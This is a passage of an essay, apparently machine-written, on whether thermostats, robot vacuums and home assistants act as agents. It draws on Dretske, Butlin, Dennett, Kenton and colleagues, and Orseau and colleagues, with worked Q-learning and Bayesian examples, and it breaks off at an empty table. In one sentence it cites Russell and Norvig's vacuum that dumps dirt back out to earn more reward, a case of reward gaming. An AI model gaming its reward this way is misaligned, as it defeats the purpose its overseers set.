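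Baker argued that acting requires the ability to form intentions. On the account she adopted, intending to do something means thinking "I shall do it" and endorsing the thought. This requires a first-person perspective, which no description can replace. For example, Oedipus can sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker then argued that a machine only transforms inputs according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person thought. She concluded that machines cannot form intentions and therefore cannot act.

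Berkich answers that Baker's account of intention is too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds. Davidson's account of intentional action includes no such thought. It does require the agent to believe that by doing one thing it will bring about another. But a system could represent itself as the thing that moves, much as a robot's map marks the robot's position, without thinking of that thing as "I". Baker later attributed a simpler kind of first-person perspective to infants and animals. A dog wants a bone, has the bone's location in mind and digs there, without any concept of itself.

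Berkich also disputes the idea that a programmer supplies everything that guides a machine, which he compares to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk. A robot can be more like a car that cuts new notches when its sensors detect an obstacle, or one that keeps the disks that worked and throws out the rest. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but they built maps, compared possible routes by slope and obstacles, and chose among them on the spot. Berkich calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort, but concedes that no one has yet shown that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

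His examples are effective against the claim that designers determine everything a robot does, but less so against the first premise, which is about goals. Mission control chose where the rover should go, just as an owner chooses the bedroom and leaves the vacuum to find a route. Most of what the rover worked out for itself was how to get there. So the machine has a goal of its own only if the second premise is false.

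### Evolution and upbringing

The second premise looks doubtful when applied to living things. Natural selection gave people hunger, but nobody concludes that hunger belongs to natural selection. A defender can reply that selection is not a person and has no goals, so there was nobody else for the goal to belong to. This reply saves the premise, but it has an odd result. Engineers can breed control programs by copying them with random changes and discarding the ones that do badly, and Berkich remarks that strictly speaking such programs have no programmer. Suppose one of them was identical, line by line, to a program that an engineer had written. A thermostat running the bred program would have a goal of its own and one running the written program would not, although both would do the same things for the same internal reasons. The defender might point out that a person still chose which programs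 to discard, but then only the choice of a standard matters, and people also chose the standard for breeding sheepdogs.

Farmers deliberately bred sheepdogs to round up sheep. The goal was originally the farmers', and they still benefit from it. Yet a collie that herds children at a picnic is doing what it wants, even though no farmer wants the children herded.

The same is true of goals that people get from their upbringing. Parents who want their daughter to love the piano may succeed, and thirty years later she plays because she loves it. The love is hers, even if her parents have since lost interest or died. One might object that it became hers because she could have given up the piano and chose not to. The second premise would then be that an implanted goal remains the other person's *unless the one who has it can reflect on it and reject it*. This version is more plausible, and the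 two thermostats, the vacuum and probably the home assistant would fail its condition. But so would the collie, who has never considered whether herding is worthwhile.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach the same conclusion about present AI systems as the argument from derivation. They define basic agency as goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and hold that it does not require consciousness, so that even a bacterium has it. Machine-learning systems lack it, they argue, because these systems work within the rigid bounds of preprogrammed objectives, which makes their goal-directedness "more apparent than real".

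The contrast with the bacterium needs more support. Natural selection fixed what the bacterium's receptors respond to before it existed, and the bacterium did not choose survival as its aim. If fixed objectives rule out agency, it is hard to see why they do so only when an engineer fixed them. Formosa and colleagues also say that the bacterium continually adapts and that AI systems do not. That is a separate objection about flexibility and learning, and a device might learn to adapt while keeping the goal its makers gave it.

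They distinguish basic agency from autonomous agency, which involves setting one's own goals and revising one's own values. They suggest that current AI systems resemble people formed by strongly oppressive socialisation, since training and feedback impose values that the systems cannot examine. The comparison fits autonomy, but a person brought up to believe that her only role is to obey still acts when she cooks dinner or locks a door. Oppression damages her control over which goals she has. If devices are like her, the fact that their goals come from outside counts against their autonomy but doesn't settle whether they act.

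Ownership by location, the view that a goal belongs to whatever contains it, also has some merit. A robot vacuum's engineers wanted to make a product that cleans floors, but none of them had the goal of getting a particular flat in Leeds clean by ten this morning. The owner had that goal when she set the schedule, but the robot sets out even if she has since forgotten it. The robot's internal state steers its wheels, whoever caused that state. The goal is therefore the robot's own in the modest sense that it is located in the robot.

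### Norms that a system makes for itself

A different objection concerns what depends on the goal, and it does not matter to this objection who put the goal there. If a room stays cold, the people in it suffer and the thermostat does not. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, make this difference part of what an agent is. They set three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. A cell makes its own membrane. An observer, by contrast, decides that a desk, a lamp and a computer together form a workplace.
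- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system at least sometimes modulates its exchange with its surroundings, and does not merely undergo it.
- *Normativity.* The system regulates this exchange by norms or goals that its own organisation generates, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.

They express the asymmetry in equations, of which a simplified version is:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)
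d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)
Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects how the other changes. In the third, which holds only for certain periods, the system's state alters *p*, one of the conditions under which the two interact. For example, a diver pushes herself off a cliff with her legs, and gravity causes nearly all of her motion after that. Unlike someone who slips, she is diving, because her own movements changed the conditions from standing to falling.

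Their examples show that something can meet some of the conditions without meeting all of them. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not governed by any norm of hers, so they are not actions. A kitten is an individual with a need for warmth, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It takes in what it needs to keep rebuilding itself, and if it fails, it falls apart. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency in situations that call for such regulation, but they do not think it is necessary. Other self-sustaining networks, such as a set of habits, might also be sufficient.

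The thermostat fails on normativity. It would work just as reliably with a set point of 5 °C or 35 °C, and nothing about how it keeps going makes one value right for it. The paper states that researchers should not take a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside. This resembles the argument from derivation, but the two differ on some cases. Suppose biologists deliberately gave a bacterium a new goal by altering it to feed on spilled oil and swim towards it. The bacterium's survival would still depend on reaching the oil, so it would still be an agent on this account, but under the second premise the goal would belong to the biologists.

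Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to language models such as the one in a home assistant. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, and the error measure that its training reduces comes from outside. They call it automatic, because it operates without supervision, but not autonomous. They also call it reactive, because it responds only when prompted. They grant that this partly changes when engineers let a model prompt itself and use tools. A home assistant moves in that direction when it starts a routine because a camera detected something, but it loses nothing of its own if the routine fails.

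### The vacuum that recharges itself

Of the four devices, the vacuum comes closest to meeting these conditions. *Defining Agency* requires a network of processes in which each depends on another, supports another, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The vacuum's driving and charging support each other in this way, since it drives to its dock when its battery runs low, and charging allows it to drive again. It also regulates its exchange with its surroundings by leaving the dock, breaking off cleaning and returning. If it fails to reach the dock, it runs out of charge and stops, without an engineer having to program this.

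A robot vacuum's recharging resembles feeding, but only slightly. A bacterium's food becomes part of its body and sustains the processes that build the membrane and machinery it uses to find more food. The vacuum uses its charge to turn wheels and brushes, which gradually wear out and which it cannot replace. It depends on its owner for new brushes, on the manufacturer for new batteries and on the power company for current, so recharging itself is a small part of what keeps it in existence.

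Running out of power also harms the vacuum less than starvation usually harms a living thing. If the vacuum stops under the sofa, its owner can carry it to the dock, and an hour later it is cleaning again. This difference alone is not enough to separate the vacuum from living things, since some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores and then revive. But a bacterium forms a spore in order to survive, whereas the robot lasts because plastic and metal stay in one piece without upkeep.

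The low-battery threshold shows most clearly where the norm comes from. The robot's need for power is a fact about the robot, but the 15% figure is an engineer's estimate of how much it needs to get home. If the engineer had typed 1% by mistake, the robot would run flat in the far bedroom every day, and nothing in it would register that anything was wrong. A bacterium's responses can also be badly adjusted, but this impairs the processes that produce them. *Defining Agency* also excludes regulation by a separate part that applies a fixed rule regardless of the state of the whole, which seems to describe a battery monitor. The paper admits, though, that it is unclear what to say about reflexes, which work in much the same way in animals.

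Whether acting requires a norm of this kind is disputable. Someone on hunger strike acts on purpose while doing what will destroy her body. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that she is sustaining her identity as a person with certain commitments, since they hold that habits and projects form a self-maintaining network on top of the biological one. That is a reasonable answer, but it extends "self-maintenance" well beyond a bacterium maintaining its membrane. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how this school defines value and normativity, and the ambiguity matters here. If preserving a pattern of behaviour is enough for action, a vacuum whose routines helped to keep one another going might one day qualify. But if the norm has to be a living body's survival, it becomes hard to count the hunger strike as an action.

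A defender of the cybernetic view can also point out that people can pursue a goal without having a stake in it. A night porter may pursue someone else's target of keeping a hotel at 20 °C, although he never feels the cold and his pay does not depend on it. Unlike a robot vacuum, he has a life in which other things matter to him. But the vacuum's search for its dock would still adjust to obstacles, continue when the first route failed and end on contact, even if recharging did nothing to keep the robot going.

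## What learning adds

A vacuum that drives around a chair on the way to its dock is still following the rule it left the factory with. A device that learns changes its rule, and it can do so by adjusting either what it aims at or its estimate of what its outputs cause.

### Learning targets and learning means

Two invented thermostats illustrate the difference. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and come from no product.

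One thermostat learns targets. Its set point *s* starts at 20 °C, but its owner keeps choosing *u* = 18. After each correction, the device moves its set point a fifth of the way towards her choice:

*s* ← *s* + 0.2(*u* − *s*)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value of *s*. The set point goes from 20 to 19.6, then to 19.28 and 19.02, and would end up close to 18 after enough corrections. This calculation does not involve the heater.

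The other thermostat learns means. Its set point stays at 20 °C, and it stores a number *b*, an estimate of how many degrees the room warms when the heater runs for ten minutes. After each run it measures the actual change, Δ, and moves its estimate halfway towards it:

*b* ← *b* + 0.5(Δ − *b*)

When the room is cold, the device switches the heater on unless *b* is below zero. Each run has warmed the room by one degree, so *b* is 1. Then an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, and Δ changes from +1 to −1. After one run *b* falls to 0, and after a second it falls to −0.5, so the device no longer switches the heater on when the room is cold.

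The thermostat that learns targets would do badly with the same heater. As the room got colder, the owner would turn the dial up to 24, the set point would gradually rise, and the device would run the cooling for longer.

Learning the means to a goal has a weakness too. Once the device stops running the heater in cold weather, it gets no new measurements. If the electrician comes back and corrects the wiring, *b* stays at −0.5 and the house stays cold until something makes the device run the heater again. Tore's robot vacuum was stuck in much the same way, because it never went close enough to the bedroom door to detect that it was open.

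*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. The number *b* is about the smallest such model, since it estimates what would happen to the room if the heater ran, even while the heater is off. But a device can have such a model without learning. An engineer could permanently set *b* = 1, and the estimate would be right only until the rewiring.

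### What devices on sale learn

Google's learning thermostats mostly learn targets, since they build their schedules largely from the temperatures people choose. According to Google Nest, older models keep separate schedules for heating and cooling. If the owner turns schedule learning off, the thermostat will never add a new temperature to the schedule, even if she chooses it every night. Time-To-Temperature, which estimates how long the house takes to warm up, is an example of learning about means rather than targets. But this learning covers only how fast the heating warms the house, and presupposes that it does.

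That assumption sometimes fails in real houses. A heat pump warms or cools a home depending on the position of a valve, and a thermostat setting called O/B determines which signal goes with which position. If the setting is wrong, the pump blows cold air when the thermostat calls for heat. Google's *Troubleshoot heat pump issues* tells owners to select the other option and test the system again, and its instructions cover both the learning models and the simpler one. Copeland, which makes the Sensi thermostats, also leaves this change to the user. A thermostat can therefore learn what temperature a family likes at bedtime and still need a person to correct its O/B setting.

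The patent text *Self-healing thermostat heat pump reversing valve setting* describes a device that would make the correction itself. It turns the pump on in heating mode when the set point is warmer than the room, waits for a timer to run out, then determines whether to keep or reverse its O/B setting, presumably by checking which way the temperature has moved. This would be a learning means with only two possible estimates, "heats" and "cools". Engineers can evidently build in an adaptation to a fault they have thought of, but this thermostat would not help with one they had not anticipated, such as being connected to another home's boiler.

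The other devices learn different things at different times.

| Device | What it adjusts in use | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat | Nothing | None |
| Learning thermostat | Its schedule, and its estimate of how long the house takes to warm up | Mostly targets, with some learning of means |
| Mapping vacuum | Its map of walls and doors | Means, because the map records where driving will get the robot |
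| Home assistant | The conversation and any stored notes it works from; its language model did most of its learning before release | Either, depending on what the user tells it |

In its instructions for the newest learning thermostat, Google explains how to switch the learning on and off, but not whether the thermostat or a Google server does the calculating. This affects what "the thermostat learned" means. If a server works out the new schedule, the device on the wall only receives it, and the learner is the thermostat and the server together.

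### The reversed heater

The rewired heater comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to test a definition of agency. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world "in a different way". By their definition, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent. It does the job as well as any valve, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

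They work through the definition with a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, 0.30. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two chances swap and the mouse does better to go left. The same happens if they leave the cheese alone and make the ice so treacherous that the mouse usually lands on the side it did not choose. If they make both changes at once, right is best again. A mouse whose choices follow these changes is an agent by this definition.

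The mouse must be able to find out about a change, which Kenton and colleagues call being "aware" of it. They mean only that the change lasts through many trials and that the mouse can learn from the earlier ones. If the experimenters interfere with a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, it cannot adapt, and its failure is not evidence against its agency. In a house, rewiring the heater for the winter is a fair test of the thermostat, but holding an ice cube to the sensor for a minute is not. This use of "aware" does not imply that the mouse or the thermostat feels anything.

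The same kind of experiment can separate a goal from a means to it. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adapting to how slippery the ice is. This would show that its position was only a means to the cheese. Similarly, someone could take the thermostat that learned about its heater and seal its sensor in a box at a constant temperature. The thermostat would stop adapting to what the heater did to the room, which would show that its goal was a certain sensor reading and that the warmth of the room was a means to it. The lamp beside the thermostat suggested the same answer.

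Kenton and colleagues argue that an ordinary thermostat, once built, is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone changed the heater to cool instead of heat. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* therefore adapts, and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

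The second verdict, that a thermostat together with its design process is an agent, gives no reason to say that the thermostat on the wall acts. The design process includes human designers, who would adapt to almost any change they were told about. By the same reasoning, a sofa together with its design process is an agent too, because furniture makers would build different sofas if people's knees bent the other way. The verdict reasonably explains why thermostats suit heaters so well, but the designers are the part of the combined system that adapts, and they are no longer involved once the thermostat is installed.

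The definition gives mixed results for devices that learn because "in a different way" covers so many kinds of change. A thermostat that learns only a schedule fails with the reversed heater, as the fixed one does. A thermostat that uses its Time-To-Temperature estimate to decide when to start heating will start earlier if the family replaces the boiler with a weaker one, so it adapts to changes in the heater's strength but not in its direction. The mapping vacuum adapts when someone blocks a corridor, because driving down the corridor no longer leads to the kitchen, but it would probably not adapt if a repairer swapped the wires to its wheels. No person adapts to every possible change either, so it is more useful to ask how wide a range of changes a system can handle. On that measure, the vacuum does better than either thermostat, and a person does far better than the vacuum.

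### Frozen policies

In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to gain more of some reward. Engineers often freeze the resulting policy once it performs well enough, and then deploy it. Kenton and colleagues treat such a policy like the thermostat. They count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the frozen policy, because it no longer responds to changes in the effects of its actions.

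Owners can turn off a thermostat's schedule learning. According to Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*, the device then keeps its existing schedule but stops learning from later adjustments.

It is not always obvious whether a policy counts as frozen. Russell and Norvig's function takes everything an agent has sensed so far and returns an action. By that definition, the thermostat that learned about the rewired heater never changed its policy. It followed one fixed rule, which included the formula for updating *b* and returned "on" after a history of warm runs and "off" after a history of cold ones. Learning changed only the narrower rule that sets the switch based on the present temperature. A system can therefore adapt to its circumstances without anyone altering its program.

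Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) that a language model adjusts its responses to the conversation so far without any change to its internal parameters. If a user tells a home assistant that the heater's "on" command now cools the room, the assistant may well stop sending that command in cold weather, at least while the remark remains in the text it works from. Kenton and colleagues note that a person can easily be told of such a change in plain language, and so can the assistant. Their conclusion about frozen policies holds for a policy that considers only the present moment, but not for one that also uses a record of past events.

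Miehling and colleagues build on the same definition. They call a system's agency functional, and require the system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat because its heating rule is fixed and any model of the room is only implicit in its design. They credit a language model with adaptation but rate its representation of outcomes below a self-driving car's, because the language model only associates prompts with responses, while the car models what steering and braking do. That rating covers the language model by itself, and a home assistant that reads a thermometer after each command has better evidence of its commands' effects.

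In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen systems. He considers two accounts of what an agent is. On the first, an agent is anything with the capacity to learn in the right way, so an untrained system is already an agent and stops being one when an engineer freezes it. On the second, an agent is anything that performs actions, meaning outputs with the right sort of cause, so a system gradually becomes an agent as it learns and remains one afterwards. Butlin sees some appeal in the first account but prefers the second.

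Suppose the thermostat has learned that its heater cools, and the owner then turns its learning off. That evening it leaves the heater off in the cold for the same reason as the evening before. It would be odd to say that it acted only on the first evening. Human cases also seem to support Butlin. A cook who can no longer form new memories still chops onions on purpose, with a skill she learned decades ago. Kenton and colleagues could answer that she still adapts, since she would notice a blunt knife and press harder. The thermostat would not adapt with its learning off. That difference matters somewhat, but it concerns how well the device would cope with later changes rather than why it leaves the heater off that evening.

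### How a state comes to matter for what it indicates

Butlin's interest in causes comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought and that thought of this kind requires learning. Butlin sets out three conditions that an output must meet to be an action on Dretske's account:

1. States of some type *R* inside the system go along with a feature *E* of its surroundings.
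2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in an *R* state.
3. It learns this partly *because* *R* states go along with *E*.

For example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system has a state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and a connection forms between this state and pecking. From then on, the state makes the bird peck because it occurred when red pellets were in view. Dretske said that the bird then believes there are red pellets in front of it.

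The same could happen in a robot vacuum. Suppose its camera goes into a certain state, *R*, when there is a cable on the floor, and after several tangles the robot learns to swerve whenever the camera is in *R*. The robot swerved just now because its camera was in *R*. *R* came to make it swerve because *R* occurred when there were cables, and driving over them caused tangles. In this second explanation, what *R* indicates helps to explain what the robot does.

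An engineer could have written the same rule by hand, and the robot would swerve in the same places. She would also have chosen *R* because it correlates with cables, but her choice would have depended on what she believed. If she had been wrong, and *R* correlated with sunlight on floorboards instead, she would have written the same rule and the robot would have swerved away from sunlight. Learning could have produced the rule only if *R* had correlated with cables in the cases the robot met.

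This history also makes it possible for the robot to be wrong. A state that merely correlates with something cannot be mistaken. If both cables and black ribbons put the camera in state *R*, then *R* correlates with the presence of either one, and there is no error when a ribbon triggers it. But through learning, *R* came to control the wheels because cables tangled the brush. Its function is therefore to indicate cables, and the robot makes a mistake when it swerves to avoid a ribbon. How precise the function is depends on the history. If ribbons had also tangled the brush, swerving to avoid one would be correct.

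Devices that do not learn can also be wrong, but by a standard that people set. The thermostat beside the lamp is wrong about the room's temperature because people wanted it to measure the room. Tore's vacuum was wrong about the door because, as far as anyone can tell, Roborock's engineers meant that entry to record whether the door was shut. When a device learns, the standard can come from its own history.

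Salay, in *An Unconventional Look at AI*, gives a reason to doubt that the standard is about cables. She argues that a program trained to tell cats from dogs deals only with pixels, and that outside observers see it as distinguishing the animals because they know what the pictures show. The learning happens to work because cats reliably produce certain patterns of pixels. In her view, learning about an object itself takes direct and sustained interaction with it. This is a serious objection to saying that a program trained only on photographs has states about cables. It is weaker against a robot that learned by getting stuck, since an actual cable stopped its brush. Salay would still deny that the robot perceives the cable as a whole animal does, but Dretske's three conditions do not require that.

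Dennett raised a different objection to Dretske, asking why learning should be required when evolution or design can also match an inner state to the right behaviour. The scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's own examples, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something in the plant must vary with the season and cause the change. Requiring learning would rule out plants and thermostats as agents, but Butlin rightly calls this an unsatisfying reply to Dennett, since it assumes that they are not agents. Butlin suggests that agents also need some independence from the information that went into their original form, but he accepts Dretske's requirement without fully defending it.

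Real summers and pollinators shaped the gilia, so the contrast with the engineer's belief does not help here. A defender of Dretske might say that selection worked on earlier plants, and that this particular plant never found anything out. But many devices do their learning before sale. If a manufacturer trains one robot in a test flat and copies the result into a hundred thousand others, a customer's vacuum has never tangled its own brush. Either the customer's vacuum does not act when it swerves, although the test robot did, or the test robot's history carries over to the copy. If that history carries over, it is hard to see why the gilia's genes do not also carry over the history of earlier plants.

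### Learning what leads to what

Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, an influential program from 2012 that sorts images into a thousand categories. During training, it received an image, assigned a probability to each category, and then received the correct label. An algorithm then adjusted its internal connections to make the right answer more likely next time. A pattern of activity that correlates with pandas now causes the output "panda", and it does so because it correlated with pandas during training. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it pursues no goals and hardly anyone would call it an agent. Dretske would have found this result hard to accept, since he wrote in 1993 that being artificial was incompatible with being a product of learning.

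Butlin attributes the difference to the kind of learning. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the system's outputs don't affect its next input. In reinforcement learning, each output affects the next input, and the feedback is only a reward. That reward may be zero after a move that later proves essential. A system that learns this way has to discover which outputs lead to situations where reward is available.

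Butlin explains this with a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow in the long run if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there by its current estimates, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less.

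A hypothetical robot vacuum in a hall with a low battery illustrates the effect of learning. If it finishes the corner, it earns 1 point but then runs out of power under the sofa. If it goes to its dock, it earns nothing, but once charged it can clean the bedroom for 4 points, and the run ends there. Its estimates of each action's value start at 0, future points are discounted by a factor of 0.9, and each update corrects an estimate by half its error. In three early runs, while it is still exploring, the robot happens to dock each time.

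| After run | Estimated value of docking | Estimated value of cleaning the bedroom when charged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Docking itself never earns points. On the first run, it also leads to a situation that the robot does not yet value, so the robot's estimate for docking stays at 0. On the second, the robot adds some of the bedroom's value to that estimate. By the third, the estimate is higher than finishing the corner could ever be worth.

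The vacuum with ranked drives also docks when its battery is low, because an engineer ranked docking above cleaning, whereas the learning robot docks because docking has led to a cleaner bedroom. If the charger broke, the learning robot's estimate for docking would fall and it would eventually go back to finishing the corner. The vacuum with ranked drives would still return to the broken charger whenever its battery was low.

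Butlin calls behaviour like the learning robot's instrumental and defines agency in terms of it. On his view, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and works to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode. A robot that an engineer programs to cross one particular maze is not an agent on this definition, because it behaves instrumentally without having learned to. AlexNet is not an agent either, because although it has learned, its outputs do not affect its later inputs in a way it could exploit.

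Learning and instrumental behaviour also have to be connected. Engineers could record what the learning vacuum does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy it. The copy would dock at the same moments, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training rewarded only a match with the record. He accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent either, a consequence that many people will find hard to believe.

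By this standard, a thermostat that learns a schedule is close to AlexNet. When the owner turns the dial to 18, she supplies the right answer, and the device only has to adjust towards it. The hypothetical thermostat that tracks its heater's effect is closer to being an agent, since it learns how its output changes what it will sense next and uses this to reach its set point. The mapping vacuum arguably qualifies, even if nobody trained it by reinforcement learning. Butlin counts systems that learn a model of their surroundings and then plan with it as agents, and a robot that drives away from the bedroom to reach it through the hall chooses its first move because of where it leads. An opponent could object that the robot's planner was designed and only its map was learned, and that arriving at a room is not a reward. Butlin's wording allows either reading.

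Whether the home assistant counts as an agent depends on how its developers trained its language model. Butlin argues that a model trained only to predict the next word of existing texts is not an agent, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training. He notes, however, that developers sometimes train such models further by reinforcement learning, as they did with InstructGPT, which learned to give responses that human judges preferred. In that training, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole response, so it seems to supply what Butlin says prediction lacks. Reinforcement learning has since become a routine stage in making such models. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls it the basis for agency in artificial systems.

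### The designed reward

Engineers also choose the learning rule and the reward, so anyone who accepts the argument from derivation will say that learning only makes the designer's contribution less direct. Butlin accepts that every real capacity to learn comes from either natural selection or the design of artefacts, and argues that it therefore has a function of its own. He thinks this makes it more reasonable to apply standards of success to what a system learns, since the learning was there to achieve something.

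That reply explains why there is a standard, but the objection was about whose standard it is. Learning new means to a goal changes little here, since the vacuum that learned the value of docking still maximizes points that an engineer assigned to clean floors. Learning targets doesn't seem to settle the objection either. Neither the maker nor the owner chose 19.02 °C, but the figure is only a blend of the factory setting and her corrections, and it would be strange if averaging two people's numbers made the goal the thermostat's own.

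The bird did not choose to like the taste of the pellets, but its pecking is still an action, so a fixed reward does not rule out action. A designed reward can also lead to behaviour that its designer would hate. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum that is scored on how much dirt it picks up, so it tips the dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again.

The objection also does not affect Dretske's point about explanation. The engineer who set the points for the learning vacuum knew nothing about the owner's hall, her sofa or the distance from the dock to the bedroom. If she asks why her robot stops cleaning in the corner and goes to charge, the engineer cannot answer from the design alone and would have to look up what happened on earlier runs.

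## Tests for counting a device as an agent

An owner who knows nothing about her vacuum's reward points or earlier runs can still predict that it will be on its dock by noon, because she assumes that it wants to charge and knows where the dock is. Dennett made this kind of prediction central to his account of mind, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971). He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Several researchers have since tried to turn this idea into a test for agency, and philosophers still disagree about what passing such a test would prove.

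### Three ways to predict a vacuum

Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. Suppose a vacuum is in a bedroom with two doors, has 14% of its charge left, and returns to its dock when its charge is below 15%. Each stance gives a way to predict its next move.

- *The physical stance* predicts from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. This works well for a rock sliding down a slope, the example in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. For the vacuum, it would mean calculating the turn of each wheel from the charge in the battery, the state of the circuits and the friction of the carpet. The answer would be exact in principle, but nobody could work it out before the robot had moved.
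- *The design stance* ignores most of the physics and assumes that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Anyone who has read the manual can predict that the robot will stop cleaning and leave for the dock. The prediction fails if the robot is faulty, for example if its battery gauge has stuck at 60%.
- *The intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it should believe and want, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants. The robot wants to recharge, believes that the dock is in the hall, and has just found a laundry basket in the nearer doorway. It will therefore leave by the other door, although the manual does not mention laundry baskets.

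In his account of Dennett in *Dennett's Ark* (London Review of Books), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird writes that people use the intentional stance all the time because it works. It works less well for some devices. Anyone who thought Tore's vacuum wanted to clean the bedroom would have expected it to check the door. Instead it drove a short way and gave up. Someone using the design stance, who knew the rule about remembered doors, would have predicted this. An observer could correct the intentional prediction by adding that the robot was certain the door was shut, but probably only someone who already knew the rule would think of that.

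### Why the thermostat is the simplest case

Dennett treated the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett spells out the explanation this stance would give, which is that the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 °F, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it.

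In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) point out that treating a falling stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws give the path directly.

Dennett thought the thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different parts, so its "beliefs" have little to tie them to heat or rooms. A robot vacuum's map of one flat, by contrast, fits far fewer situations.

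Bennett's own standard, the unity condition, also supports counting the vacuum as an agent. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. A physiological description would probably not reveal anything that these episodes share and other behaviour lacks, but we can group them by saying that the animal wants food. A fixed thermostat has one kind of input and one switch, so a mechanical description already covers everything it does. A vacuum reaches its dock from different rooms and around different obstacles, and "it is going to recharge" describes all these journeys. An engineer might reply that one planning routine produces them all, which would give them a mechanical unity as well.

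### Comparing a mechanism with a goal

Orseau and colleagues set out to calculate which kind of description suits a system better. They describe a *device* directly, by a rule that gives an output for each history of inputs, and an *agent* by a goal, from which an observer works out the best outputs. Any system can have a description of either kind. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal chances, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

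P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goal descriptions, and *D* is its probability averaged over all the mechanical ones. Both averages give simpler descriptions more weight. In one version, a description *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose that an observer has only one description of each kind for a vacuum's run through a flat. The mechanical one lists a turn for each situation and takes 40 bits. The other, "cover all the floor within reach", takes 30. If both fit the run equally well, only their lengths matter:

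2⁻³⁰ ÷ 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

The odds favour the goal description by 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A worse fit can cancel this advantage. If the goal description gave only a 50% chance to each of ten turns that the mechanical description predicted with certainty, the odds would halve at each turn and end up level.

Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to two of Dennett's examples. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". The other example is a part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This part chooses a move from the present position without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. Describing it mechanically would mostly mean listing a great many apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win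 at Go" takes a few words. A purely reactive system can therefore still suit a description in terms of goals.

They also tested the method in a small simulated world of squares, walls and four coloured balloons. The mechanical descriptions specified which way a triangle would move given its last move and what was in front of it. The goal descriptions specified which balloon it was heading for and allowed for some mistakes. The experimenters chose the triangle's path and calculated the probabilities used to derive the approximate odds below.

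| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
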